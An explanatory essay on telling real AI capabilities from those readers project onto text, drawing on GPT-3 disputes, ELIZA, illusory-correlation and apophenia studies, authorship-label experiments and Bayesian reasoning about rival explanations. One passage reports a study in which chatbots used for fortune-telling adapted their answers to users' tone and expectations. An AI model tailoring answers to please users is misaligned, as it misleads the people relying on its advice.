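# How to Tell Whether a New AI Capability Is Real or Read into the Text

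## The problem: one text, opposite verdicts

GPT-3 is a language model that the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020 and opened to a limited number of outside users that summer. A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text and predicts how it will continue. GPT-3 learned to do this from some 450 gigabytes of training text. Nobody programmed in rules for grammar or arithmetic, or facts about everyday things. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusted the model's 175 billion internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to what people had written next.

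A person types a prompt, which can be a question, an instruction or the opening of a story, and the model continues the text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every entry in a list of about 50,000 words and word fragments. The software then draws one entry at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a sensible answer on one run and nonsense on the next.

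OpenAI published GPT-3's scores on a range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. But most people who formed an opinion of GPT-3 that summer based it on samples of its writing.

### Three readers in 2020

Gwern Branwen, a writer who had used the earlier model GPT-2 to generate poetry, got access to GPT-3 in June and tried it on poems, parodies, puns and dialogues. Branwen found the results "creative, witty, deep, meta, and often beautiful". One of them is a paragraph about the limits of computers, which Branwen put, unannounced, where readers expected Branwen's own list of GPT-3's weaknesses. According to the paragraph, AI programs "will never have a sense of humor" or experience art, love or loneliness. Branwen then reveals that GPT-3 wrote it. Branwen inferred from such samples that GPT-3 could handle abstractions, such as the style of a genre, that GPT-2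 could not. The inference may well be right, but the paragraph on its own is fairly stock writing, and much of the joke comes from where Branwen put it.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, came to the opposite verdict in August. OpenAI had not given them research access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran a small number of prompts for them. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* they reported serious failures in every domain of reasoning they tried. Their best-known prompt describes someone who pours a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, sniffs it but smells nothing because of a bad cold, and drinks it out of thirst. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis inferred that the model took grape juice for a poison, even though shops sell the two juices ready mixed. They argued that GPT-3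 wrote this because sentences about dying often follow sentences like the ones in the prompt, and that it learns such correlations between words but nothing about the world.

The same explanation supports a more favorable reading. A passage that dwells on a drink's smell and the drinker's blocked nose sounds like the start of a poisoning story, and a novelist asked for the next line might kill the drinker too. The testers hadn't asked whether the mixture was safe. When they reworded the prompt as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 picked the right answer. Marcus and Davis wrote that an optimist will conclude that the model had the knowledge all along and that the wording confused it. They themselves concluded that users can't trust the answers, because they can't know beforehand which wording will work. Both camps accepted both outputs but disagreed about which one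 to treat as the accident.

The model samples its continuations at random, and the essay gives only one for each prompt, so readers also cannot tell whether the drinker dies on nearly every run or on one run in fifty.

Guillaume Thierry, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Bangor University, offered a third reading in *AI called GPT-3 can write like a human*. He argued that human brains extract meaning from whatever is in front of them, and that when people read GPT-3's output "our brain is doing most of the work". His example was a sentence by GPT-2: "I am interested in understanding the origins of language." On his account, the program condensed something humans have written many times, and the reader imagines an interested speaker where there is none.

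This describes readers well, but it is weak evidence about GPT-3, because readers do the same work on a letter from a friend, who does understand it. Thierry also concludes that neither GPT-3 nor any successor could ever reason. That conclusion rests on the separate premises that a program without experience of the world cannot have human-like internal representations and that, as the philosopher John Searle held, only machines with the causal powers of brains could think. Anyone who accepts those premises can reach the conclusion without looking at samples.

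### The inkblot comparison

In 1921 the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published ten symmetrical inkblots. In the Rorschach test, a psychologist shows a person the inkblots one at a time and asks what each might be. One person sees a bat and another sees two dancers. Since both are looking at the same inkblot, the difference has to come from the viewers, and the psychologist hopes to learn something about them from it, though how well this works has long been disputed.

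The dispute over GPT-3 looks much like the Rorschach problem, in which an output is so ambiguous that the verdict on it depends more on the reader than on the model. The cranberry story is a fair example, because readers see either a muddled machine or a competent storyteller in it, depending on which they expect.

An inkblot has no correct reading, so a person who sees dancers instead of a bat has made no mistake. But a model either has an ability or lacks it. In 2020, there was a correct answer to whether GPT-3 could tell a harmless drink from a poisonous one, even if that answer was untidy ("yes, when the prompt asks directly; often not, in the middle of a story"). It therefore helps to reserve the word "capability" for what a model can do reliably over a stated range of tasks and conditions, rather than for what it did once.

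Unlike an inkblot, a model can be tested further with new prompts. A tester can replace the grape juice with bleach or milk, run each version fifty times, and count how often the drinker dies. Equal death rates from milk and bleach would count against the friendly reading, while deaths from bleach alone would count against Marcus and Davis's reading.

### ELIZA

Readers had been seeing understanding in machine text for half a century before GPT-3. In the first famous case, anyone can check that the program had no understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in *ELIZA* (1966). A user typed sentences, and ELIZA replied in the manner of a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's words as questions.

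ELIZA scanned the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template for that keyword, and put some of the pieces into a reply. For example, one template matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". Its rule puts the words between "you" and "me" into the blank in "What makes you think I ___ you". "It seems that you hate me" therefore becomes "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works equally well with a nonsense verb in place of "hate".

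Weizenbaum chose the role of a psychotherapist for ELIZA because patients assume that a psychiatrist's remarks have a purpose. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Users also assumed ELIZA's remarks had a purpose, and they credited it with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. Weizenbaum observed that the users had contributed all of these to the conversation themselves.

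Weizenbaum's sample dialogue shows how well ELIZA could do. A user complains about men, including a boyfriend and a father, and near the end types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the boyfriend made the user come here. This is the most perceptive reply in the exchange, but ELIZA produced it because it found no keyword. When that happened, the program put something the user had typed earlier into a stock frame. As Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, every other reply drew only on the sentence just before it, and any continuity a reader perceived across those replies was an illusion.

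The same article contains the story that made ELIZA famous. Weizenbaum's secretary had long watched him build the program and knew what it was. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how strong the illusion was. The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because a person may want privacy for what she types without believing that the machine understands it. More directly, Weizenbaum wrote in the 1966 paper that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, though he gave no numbers. The tendency to project human qualities onto a machine is now called the ELIZA effect, according to Smithsonian magazine's history of the program.

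Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for experiments on how people interpret machines, not as a chatbot. Weizenbaum suggested, for instance, making the program worse in controlled steps to find when users stop believing in it. He outlined such studies but never carried them out. Shrager also insists that the illusion comes from ordinary interpretation rather than an abnormal error, since people constantly assign meaning to what they read and would be helpless if they stopped.

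Weizenbaum noticed the opposite reaction as well. Once a program is explained in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and demotes it from intelligent to a curiosity, though its behaviour hasn't changed. The demotion is fair for ELIZA, because its rules are short enough to read through and none of them deals with meaning. Nobody can read through GPT-3's 175 billion numbers and check the same thing. ELIZA proves that people can see understanding where there is none, but not that they are wrong whenever they see it. The description "it only predicts the next word" doesn't settle the question either, because it is too general to show which tasks GPT-3 can handle.

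### What researchers believe

Experts disagree too. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the field that builds and studies language software (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). Of the 480 who completed the survey, the published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the preceding three years. One item was the claim that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Among those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

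The item was about what some such model could do in principle, so the answers were not a verdict on GPT-3. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked each person to answer according to how the field ought to use the word, so part of the disagreement must be about vocabulary. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. It is hard to explain that gap by one side having seen better evidence, since both read the same literature. Only 36% thought text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle, so some of the people who believed a model might understand language also believed that no written test would show it.

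The closest thing to a follow-up is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), for which Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers in several fields about intelligence between November 2024 and January 2025. About 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. Answers varied by career stage, with about 56% of students agreeing and about 77% of senior researchers disagreeing. Researchers whose own goal was to build intelligent systems were more likely to say that such systems already existed.

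Højer and colleagues also asked respondents to tick the qualities that current systems lacked, and only about a third ticked understanding. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since the even split of 2022. That reading needs some caution because the two questions differ, and an unticked box is weak evidence that a respondent thinks current systems have that quality. For example, 47% of the same respondents did not tick embodiment, which a text chatbot plainly lacks. Perhaps more telling, 62% believed that no adequate test of intelligence exists.

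### The dispute in late 2026

Those answers predate the present generation of models. AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics, and GPT-3's trouble with fruit juice is dated. The argument about what the outputs show has changed much less. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans. A month later the commentator Andy Masley published *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026). Masley says at the outset that he does not claim models have minds like ours, and he does not argue that they have first-person experience. So despite the contrasting titles, someone could accept both his thesis and Mitchell's without changing any prediction about what a model will do.

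Some researchers have tried to repair the vocabulary used for large language models (LLMs). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Yildirim and Paul to credit models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. Other cognitive scientists replied that the models know nothing in the human sense, so the new term led to the same dispute. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It lists both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as errors, and replaces the question of whether the system has a mind with the question of which tasks it can reliably perform. People who disagree about minds can still agree on how to test performance on those tasks.

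When a model solves an open mathematical problem, that shows its capability is real for that problem. Mathematics is the easy case in this sense, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who reads it. Most of what people ask of models, such as medical advice, a business plan, a summary of a legal dispute, or an idea for an experiment, has no such check. Readers often rely on their impressions instead, and those can be wrong in two directions.

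A false positive occurs when people credit a model with an ability it lacks. Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character, and added that nobody should take medical advice from such an actor playing a doctor. This error can harm a patient who asks a model whether two medicines are safe together and takes its fluent, confident reply as evidence that it knows pharmacology.

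A false negative is an ability that the model has but people miss. Suppose a company tests whether its new model can break into computer networks. Its testers try a few clumsy prompts, get garbled replies, and conclude that it can't, so the company releases the model without safeguards. As the second version of the juice question showed, a different wording can be enough to get the right answer, and an attacker may find one that works.

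## Why readers see different things in the same text

Both errors begin when a reader treats a feature of a text, such as a fluent style or a silly mistake, as a sign of what the model can do. Psychologists studied this habit long before language models existed, and some of their best evidence is about psychologists themselves.

### Links that were not there

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws human figures and a psychologist infers the patient's personality from them. In 1967 Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which traits. As Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld recount in *Illusory Correlation* (2015), 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large or emphasised head to intelligence. Earlier studies had tested these links and failed to confirm them.

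The Chapmans then showed drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, so there was no real link between any feature of the drawings and any trait. Yet when asked which features went with which traits, the students reported the same links as the clinicians, such as odd eyes with suspicion and broad shoulders with worry about manliness.

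In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the experiment with Rorschach responses. Most clinicians held that certain responses, such as seeing feminine clothing in a blot, indicated homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. The students again reported the same links as the clinicians, although the Chapmans had arranged the material to contain none. Psychologists call it an illusory correlation when a person reports a link between two kinds of event that is absent, weaker than reported, or reversed.

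*Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) explains how untrained students could reproduce, within one session, a mistake made by graphologists, who read personality from handwriting. The researchers gave 78 students fifteen minutes with 40 handwritten copies of the same recipe, each randomly paired with an invented personality profile. For half the students, every personality score was reversed. If the students had been reading the data, the two groups' judgments should have pointed in opposite directions or shown no pattern, but they correlated at 0.83.

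A separate group of 80 students saw no handwriting and only rated how close certain words were in meaning, such as "large" and "egotistical". These ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the first students' judgments. People linked large writing with egotism because they associate the two words. More viewing time is unlikely to correct this, since King and Koehler point out that the Chapmans' students saw the false links just as strongly when they viewed the drawings on three successive days, or for as long as they wished.

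"Fluent" and "knowledgeable" also go together, as do "childish mistake" and "no understanding". Someone who reads AI text through the first pair will come away impressed, and someone who reads it through the second will not. To find out whether either association holds for a given model, a reader has to count four kinds of case. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, some in a confident tone and some in a hesitant one:

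| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 48 | 12 |
| Hesitant tone | 32 | 8 |

The model was right in 80% of its confident answers (48 of 60) and 80% of its hesitant ones (32 of 40), so its tone is no guide to whether it knows the answer. The 48 confident, correct answers still leave a strong impression. Watts and colleagues report that people estimate a link mainly from the top left cell, where both things happened, and have trouble remembering cases where something failed to happen. People also rarely post screenshots of hesitant answers that turned out to be correct. A sceptic's collection of absurd mistakes similarly leaves out how often the model got comparable questions right.

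### Experts and inkblots

Training does not always stop readers from seeing links that aren't there. In 1976 Dowling and Graham tested this with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire with ten scales, such as "Depression". Students studied items that paired scale names with descriptions of behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible". No description appeared with one scale more often than with another. According to Watts and colleagues, undergraduates still reported a link for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine.

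Perhaps the course had taught the graduate students more about what the scale names mean, and so gave them more associations to find. The two groups will have differed in other ways too, and a course differs from years of practice. Still, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2001), in *What's Wrong with This Picture?*, mention a study in which experts on the Draw-a-Person test were worse than graduate students at telling normal people from disturbed ones. A researcher who knows a lot about language models may well be better at testing them, but that knowledge does not make their impression of a single output reliable.

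Ambiguous material can still carry information. In the 1970s the psychologist John Exner introduced the Comprehensive System, detailed rules for giving the Rorschach test and interpreting the responses. Lilienfeld and colleagues wrote that two scorers agreed strongly on only about half of the characteristics, and that the test failed to detect most psychiatric conditions, except for schizophrenia and other conditions marked by disordered thinking.

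Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *The validity of individual Rorschach variables*, later pooled the published evidence on how well the system's 65 main scores matched outside criteria such as diagnoses and observers' ratings. They found excellent support for 13 scores, good support for 17, modest support for 10, and little or none for another 13. The remaining 12 had no relevant studies. The best-supported scores mostly measured how people perceive and think.

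In *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices*, Wood, Garb, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2015), who were critics of the Rorschach test, accepted "compelling evidence" that four categories of cognitive scores are related to cognitive ability or impairment and to disordered thought. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*, report that the critics also withdrew their call for a moratorium on using the test in practice. The two sides kept arguing about whether journals had left out negative results for four of the scores.

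Researchers could settle this because fixed scoring rules let them compare each score with something outside the inkblot. The rules alone did not make the scores valid, and 25 of the 65 had weak or no evidence behind them. A checklist for grading AI text needs the same outside comparison. If graders award points for "depth", for example, someone has to show that models with more points also do better on a measure that graders' taste cannot influence.

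### A tendency that differs between people

The Chapmans' students mostly erred in the same direction, but people also differ in how readily they see patterns. Psychologists can measure apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns where there are none, with material whose contents they control. In *A False-Positive Detection Bias as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy* (2014), Grant, Balser and colleagues showed 131 healthy people 216 strings of 15 letters. Some strings contained a word, some a non-word, and some only random letters. Participants reported whether they thought they had seen a word. A person's false-alarm rate is the share of random-letter strings in which they reported one.

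Blain and colleagues (2020), in *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives*, asked which people most often report patterns that aren't there. In one sample, 1,193 people identified digits, recognised emotions and judged what others were thinking. In another, 195 people did a listening task and a word association task. These false alarms were more common among people who scored high on openness, a trait that covers imagination and interest in art, or on psychoticism, which covers mild forms of the odd perceptions and beliefs found in schizophrenia. This held whether or not the researchers controlled for intelligence. Neither trait was related to missing patterns that were there.

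*Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception* provides some evidence that people who see more patterns don't also catch more real ones. People with stronger paranormal beliefs raised more false alarms. If they were simply saying "yes" more often, they should also have missed fewer real patterns, but the researchers found no relation between paranormal belief and missed patterns.

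Personality is a poor predictor of whether a particular reader will over-read a text. In *You Don't See What I See*, scores on a scale of unusual experiences accounted for between 4% and 10% of the variation in false alarms on two visual tasks. *No Correlation Between Perception of Meaning and Positive Schizotypy* reports no relation between a similar score and false alarms among female college students. These experiments used images, sounds and short strings rather than AI text. Finding out whether an assessor over-reads AI text would require counting their false alarms on it.

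*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in text because the text resembles what human thought produces. Ordinary pareidolia is seeing, for example, a face in a cloud. The cues in text include coherence, emotional expression and self-reference. The impression may persist even when readers know that a computer wrote the words.

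The review connects this with an evolutionary argument by the psychologist Justin Barrett. Mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does little harm, but missing a real predator can be fatal, so evolution would favour brains that detect agents too often. This is a plausible explanation of where the tendency comes from, but as with ELIZA, it does not show that readers are wrong whenever they see a mental capacity in a text, as the review acknowledges.

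### Hopes, fears and fortune-tellers

Motivated reading means interpreting evidence so that it supports what one hopes, fears or has already said in public. It can explain why one person reads a text by one company's model generously and a similar text by a rival's model harshly, which a general readiness to see patterns cannot explain.

Fear can affect what readers see in a text. In 1989 Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed women pictures of snakes or spiders, mixed with pictures of flowers and mushrooms. An electric shock, a tone or nothing followed each picture, and each outcome was equally common after each kind of picture. As Watts and colleagues describe it, women who strongly feared the animals overestimated how often a shock had followed pictures of them. Similarly, someone who fears AI may mistake a menacing sentence for a plan, and so credit the model with more ability than an enthusiast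 would.

Readers can easily interpret vague text to suit their motives. In the Barnum effect, people accept general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves because they supply the details from their own lives. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, analysed 1,045 social media posts and interviewed 20 users, and observed this effect among people who ask chatbots about their future. One user was looking for a lost ring, and DeepSeek predicted it was "near the water source". The user found it in the kitchen sink and promised to stand by DeepSeek. The prediction would have seemed just as accurate if the ring had been in a bathroom, in a washing machine or near a garden hose.

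Participants' motives were evident in the interviews. One participant was thinking of resigning but worried about it, and asked a model for career advice. The model advised against quitting that year, and the participant stayed. Another was already inclined to remain in a department and felt surer after getting a matching prediction. In trials during the interviews, 17 of the 20 participants noticed that the model adapted its answers to their tone and expectations, and two of them welcomed it. So a chatbot, unlike an inkblot, can shape the ambiguous material it produces to the reader's wishes.

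Lin and colleagues attribute their findings to motivated reasoning, the Barnum effect and confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes). The explanation fits, but they had no comparison group, such as users who unknowingly received a stranger's fortune. People are also more likely to post about finding a lost ring in the sink than about failing to find one.

Some sceptics apply the same explanation to chatbots in general. *The LLMentalist Effect* (Bjarnason, 2023) compares chatbots to stage psychics who use cold reading. The psychic makes a statement that sounds specific but is true of many people, someone in the audience reacts, and the psychic builds on the reaction until that person feels understood. Bjarnason argues that in both cases the intelligence is in the mind of the listener or user. This is persuasive for horoscopes, life advice and flattering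 comments on a business plan, but not for a computer program that runs and returns the right results, because the user's interpretation doesn't affect whether the program works.

By 2023 Bjarnason had also titled a book *The Intelligence Illusion*, which publicly committed him to one verdict, just as a product launch commits a company to the opposite one. Neither commitment shows that the argument is wrong. But readers who discount the company's demonstrations because of its commitment should be equally cautious about the essay's examples.

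### What a label changes

The most direct way to separate the reader's contribution from the text's is to keep the text fixed and change what readers believe about it. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did this with *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had OpenAI's model GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the style in question, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some readers saw the true authors' names, some saw the names swapped, and some saw no names. Thirteen AI models did the same task. The table gives the share of choices that went to the passage by GPT-4:

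| What the judges saw | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |

Swapping the names moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up a human prejudice in training. Whatever the cause, using a model as the judge does not remove the influence of the names. Haverals and Martin also found that judges praised a feature under one name and faulted the same feature under the other.

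One of the labels named Queneau, a celebrated stylist, so the labels did more than distinguish a human from a machine. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar shift, but they did so only with the AI judges. Queneau's name may still account for much of the shift among human readers.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) reports a different result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one of them, attributed to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to Claude, or to nobody, and rated it on seven-point scales for creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend it. Among the 254 people in the final analysis, the label had no reliable effect on any of the four ratings. But people typically thought the story had taken 148 minutes to write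 when it was attributed to J. Taylor, and 6 minutes when it was attributed to Claude.

Several things could explain the difference. Haverals and Martin's readers saw two passages side by side under different names and had to pick one. If the passages seem about equally good, a slight preference for human work is enough to decide the choice, though it might not shift a rating by one point. J. Taylor also has no reputation that might sway readers. Finally, judging whether a passage is good Cockney is a narrower task than judging whether a story is enjoyable.

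Sample size also matters. Todasco and Cesare had enough participants to detect a medium effect but not a small one, and the effect that Haverals and Martin found in people is fairly small by the usual conventions. Stories by "J. Taylor" averaged 0.2 points more than stories by "Claude", so a small penalty may exist, but the stories without any author scored lowest, which a simple prejudice against AI would not explain. Averages also depend on who takes part. Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story under Claude's name, while those with a high opinion showed little or no such reluctance. The label was also weak, since 43 of the original 300 participants could not correctly say afterwards who the author was supposed to be. Todasco and Cesare excluded them.

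Repeating the paired comparison with people, using the plain labels, would help identify the cause of the shift. If the shift disappeared, Queneau's fame would be the likely cause. If it remained, the side-by-side format or the larger sample would be the better explanation.

Beliefs about AI in general are just as easy to change. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to one of four groups. Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the fourth watched no video. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as doing computations and feeling tired.

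People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said. The difference appeared in ratings of thinking and emotions, but not of bodily capacities such as tiredness. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 604 people nine months later. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings.

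The shift is modest, and 2.76 is still well below the middle of the scale. Chen and colleagues also measured it right after the video, so some participants may have repeated the view they thought was expected. But the models were the same for every group, and less than five minutes of framing changed what people thought the models were. The companion group also trusted the models' answers less than the tool group did, so crediting a model with a mind was not the same as relying on it.

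### Three causes, three remedies

People may read too much into AI text because they have a low threshold for seeing meaning, a stake in the verdict, or a reasonable prior belief. Not all of these are biases, and they shouldn't all be corrected the same way.

A reader with a low threshold for seeing meaning will find it in any text, whether that is depth in ELIZA's replies or words in random letters. Warnings may not help much. Watts and colleagues report that telling people about hindsight bias and asking them to resist it has largely failed, and they knew of no such research on illusory correlation. A sham control is more promising. An organiser mixes in material known to lack the ability, counts how often each reader sees the ability there anyway, and discounts that reader's other sightings accordingly.

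A stake in the result can bias a reader in one direction. An investor may accept a weak argument from their own company's model but pick apart the same argument from a competitor's, and a critic who has predicted in print that a model will fail may judge it too harshly. Testing readers with sham material can fail to reveal this bias, because an investor may be strict about anything that doesn't affect the investment. The remedy is to keep readers from knowing which verdict they would welcome, usually by hiding the source, and to agree on what counts as success before anyone reads the outputs.

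A reader's prior belief is reasonable when it draws on real information. Someone who cannot tell good mock Latin from bad has a sensible reason to prefer the passage with Queneau's name on it. That belief can still be wrong in a particular case, and readers who saw no names slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. Hiding the source can make the test cleaner, but it also removes knowledge that is useful outside the test. It is better to ask what evidence the belief rests on and whether that evidence is still current. Expectations based on GPT-3's behavior in 2020 were reasonable then but are a poor guide to a model released in 2026.

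New evidence also helps distinguish a reader's prior belief from a stake in the answer. Two readers who start with different but reasonable expectations should move closer together as test results come in. If one of them keeps the same verdict whatever the results, the readers' different starting expectations no longer explain the disagreement.

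## Turning the impression into a claim that can fail

Test results can narrow a disagreement between two readers only if they agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The claim "This model understands pharmacology" doesn't specify this, so one reader can attribute every correct answer to understanding while the other attributes the same answers to memory. An assessor should therefore begin by writing down the ability, the range of tasks it should cover, and the rival accounts, which are other specific ways the model could have produced the output.

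### Five rival accounts

Suppose a user asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model replies that they are not, because one stops the liver from breaking down the other, which then builds up in the blood. The answer is correct, and the user concludes that the model can work out how medicines interact from what they do in the body. But a doubter can explain the correct answer in at least five other ways.

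The model may have reproduced a passage from its training text, such as the warning in a leaflet. If so, it should answer well about pairs of medicines that leaflets discuss and poorly about medicines that are new or invented. It should also often give the same answer after the user changes a detail that ought to change the answer.

Or the model may have combined the answers for many similar pairs without having seen this one. If it is interpolating like this, it should do well with a new medicine that closely resembles familiar ones, and worse as the resemblance decreases. Showing that the exact question was absent from the training data does not rule out interpolation.

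A shortcut is a superficial cue that lets a model answer correctly without having the ability. People mostly ask about combinations that worry them, so a model that calls every combination unsafe will often be right, even though it is wrong about all the harmless ones.

Human steering means that a person supplied part of the answer, perhaps by asking "isn't it dangerous to take these together?", by objecting until the model changed its answer, or by showing only the best of twenty replies. If steering explains the success, the success should disappear when someone who doesn't know the answer asks a fixed question once and keeps the reply.

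Finally, the reply may have been vague. "Some patients may experience interactions" fits almost any pair of drugs, and a reader who knows pharmacology fills in the specifics, much as the user of DeepSeek did with the lost ring. If that is why the reply seemed right, the model should do no better than chance when it has to choose between definite answers.

Whether another explanation undermines a claim about a model depends on the claim. A patient asking about two common medicines has no reason to mind if the model is recalling the answer, since a pharmacist's reference book is also useful because it records what is already known. Recall undermines only the stronger claim that the model can work out interactions nobody has written down. Each claim also needs a null hypothesis, which describes what the outputs would look like if the model lacked the ability. Research on ape language often didn't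 have one.

### How far one output should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an output should change someone's mind. With one ability and one rival, here recall, it is:

new belief = (old belief × P(output if ability)) ÷ (old belief × P(output if ability) + (1 − old belief) × P(output if recall))

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability, and an enthusiast thinks there is an 80% chance. Both see the model give a good answer about two common medicines. They agree that a model with the ability would have a 90% chance of giving such an answer, and a model relying on recall would have a 60% chance. The sceptic's estimate therefore rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%.

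Now suppose they had instead used a question about invented medicines, which a model relying on recall would answer correctly with probability only 0.1. The table shows each reader's updated beliefs, starting from the original beliefs every time.

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | 30% | 80% |
| Good answer, common medicines (0.9 against 0.6) | 39% | 86% |
| Good answer, invented medicines (0.9 against 0.1) | 79% | 97% |
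| Bad answer, invented medicines (0.1 against 0.9) | 5% | 31% |

After the answer about common medicines, the readers disagree almost as much as before. If recall had also had a 0.9 chance of producing that answer, neither reader's estimate would have changed, however impressive the answer was. The sceptic would think the ability likely after a good answer about the invented medicines, and the enthusiast would think it unlikely after a bad one.

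More answers about common medicines add less evidence than independent answers would, because if a leaflet in the training data covers one pair, other leaflets probably cover the rest. The readers also have to set the probabilities before they see the answer. Otherwise a sceptic can see a correct answer and then decide that recall would have produced it. A question that distinguishes the ability from recall may not distinguish it from a shortcut, so each rival explanation needs its own calculation.

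### Whether pattern-matching is a rival

Many sceptics offer the more general explanation that the model is "just pattern-matching". This belongs on the list only if it predicts something that understanding doesn't.

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument for treating the two as opposites. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language, the strings of words, cannot learn meaning, which connects the words to something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it doesn't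 know what a bear or a stick is. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this alongside Stevan Harnad's older comparison with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese.

The octopus story combines a prediction with a thesis about the word "meaning". The prediction is that the octopus will fail when it needs to know about the world, but whether it fails depends on what it has read. A language model's training text contains a lot about fighting bears, which two islanders would rarely discuss. No test result could refute the thesis, because Bender and Koller could accept that a model gives excellent advice about bears and still deny that it knows what a bear is.

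*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) replies that "understanding" has several meanings, and that text is obviously enough for knowing how concepts relate to each other but obviously not for being able to act in the world. The first claim needs evidence, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers some. Models trained on text and models trained on images both represent things as long lists of numbers, and a simple linear transformation can bring the two sets of representations close together. So text carries some of the structure of the visible world, though a model that has this structure may not use it for a given answer.

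Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed both sides of the argument over whether language models understand, at a time when GPT-3 was still prominent. Those who credited models with understanding pointed to fluent text and high benchmark scores. Their opponents replied that the models had no experience of the world, and that some high scores came from shortcuts. BERT came close to human performance on a test of arguments by using cues such as the word "not". Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to concepts, compact mental models of causes that let people generalise and reason about what would have happened otherwise. They ask whether language models form anything similar and, if not, whether enormous systems of correlations could serve the same purpose. They also ask whether, in that case, it would still make sense to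 call the correlations "spurious".

Several philosophers object to dismissing a capacity with the word "just". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it a "Redescription Fallacy" to argue that a system cannot have a capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-word prediction. By the same reasoning, a chess computer could not play chess, because it only switches transistors on and off. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) uses the cautious phrase "pattern completion", but explains how a suitable prompt turns a reasoning problem into a prediction problem that pattern completion can solve.

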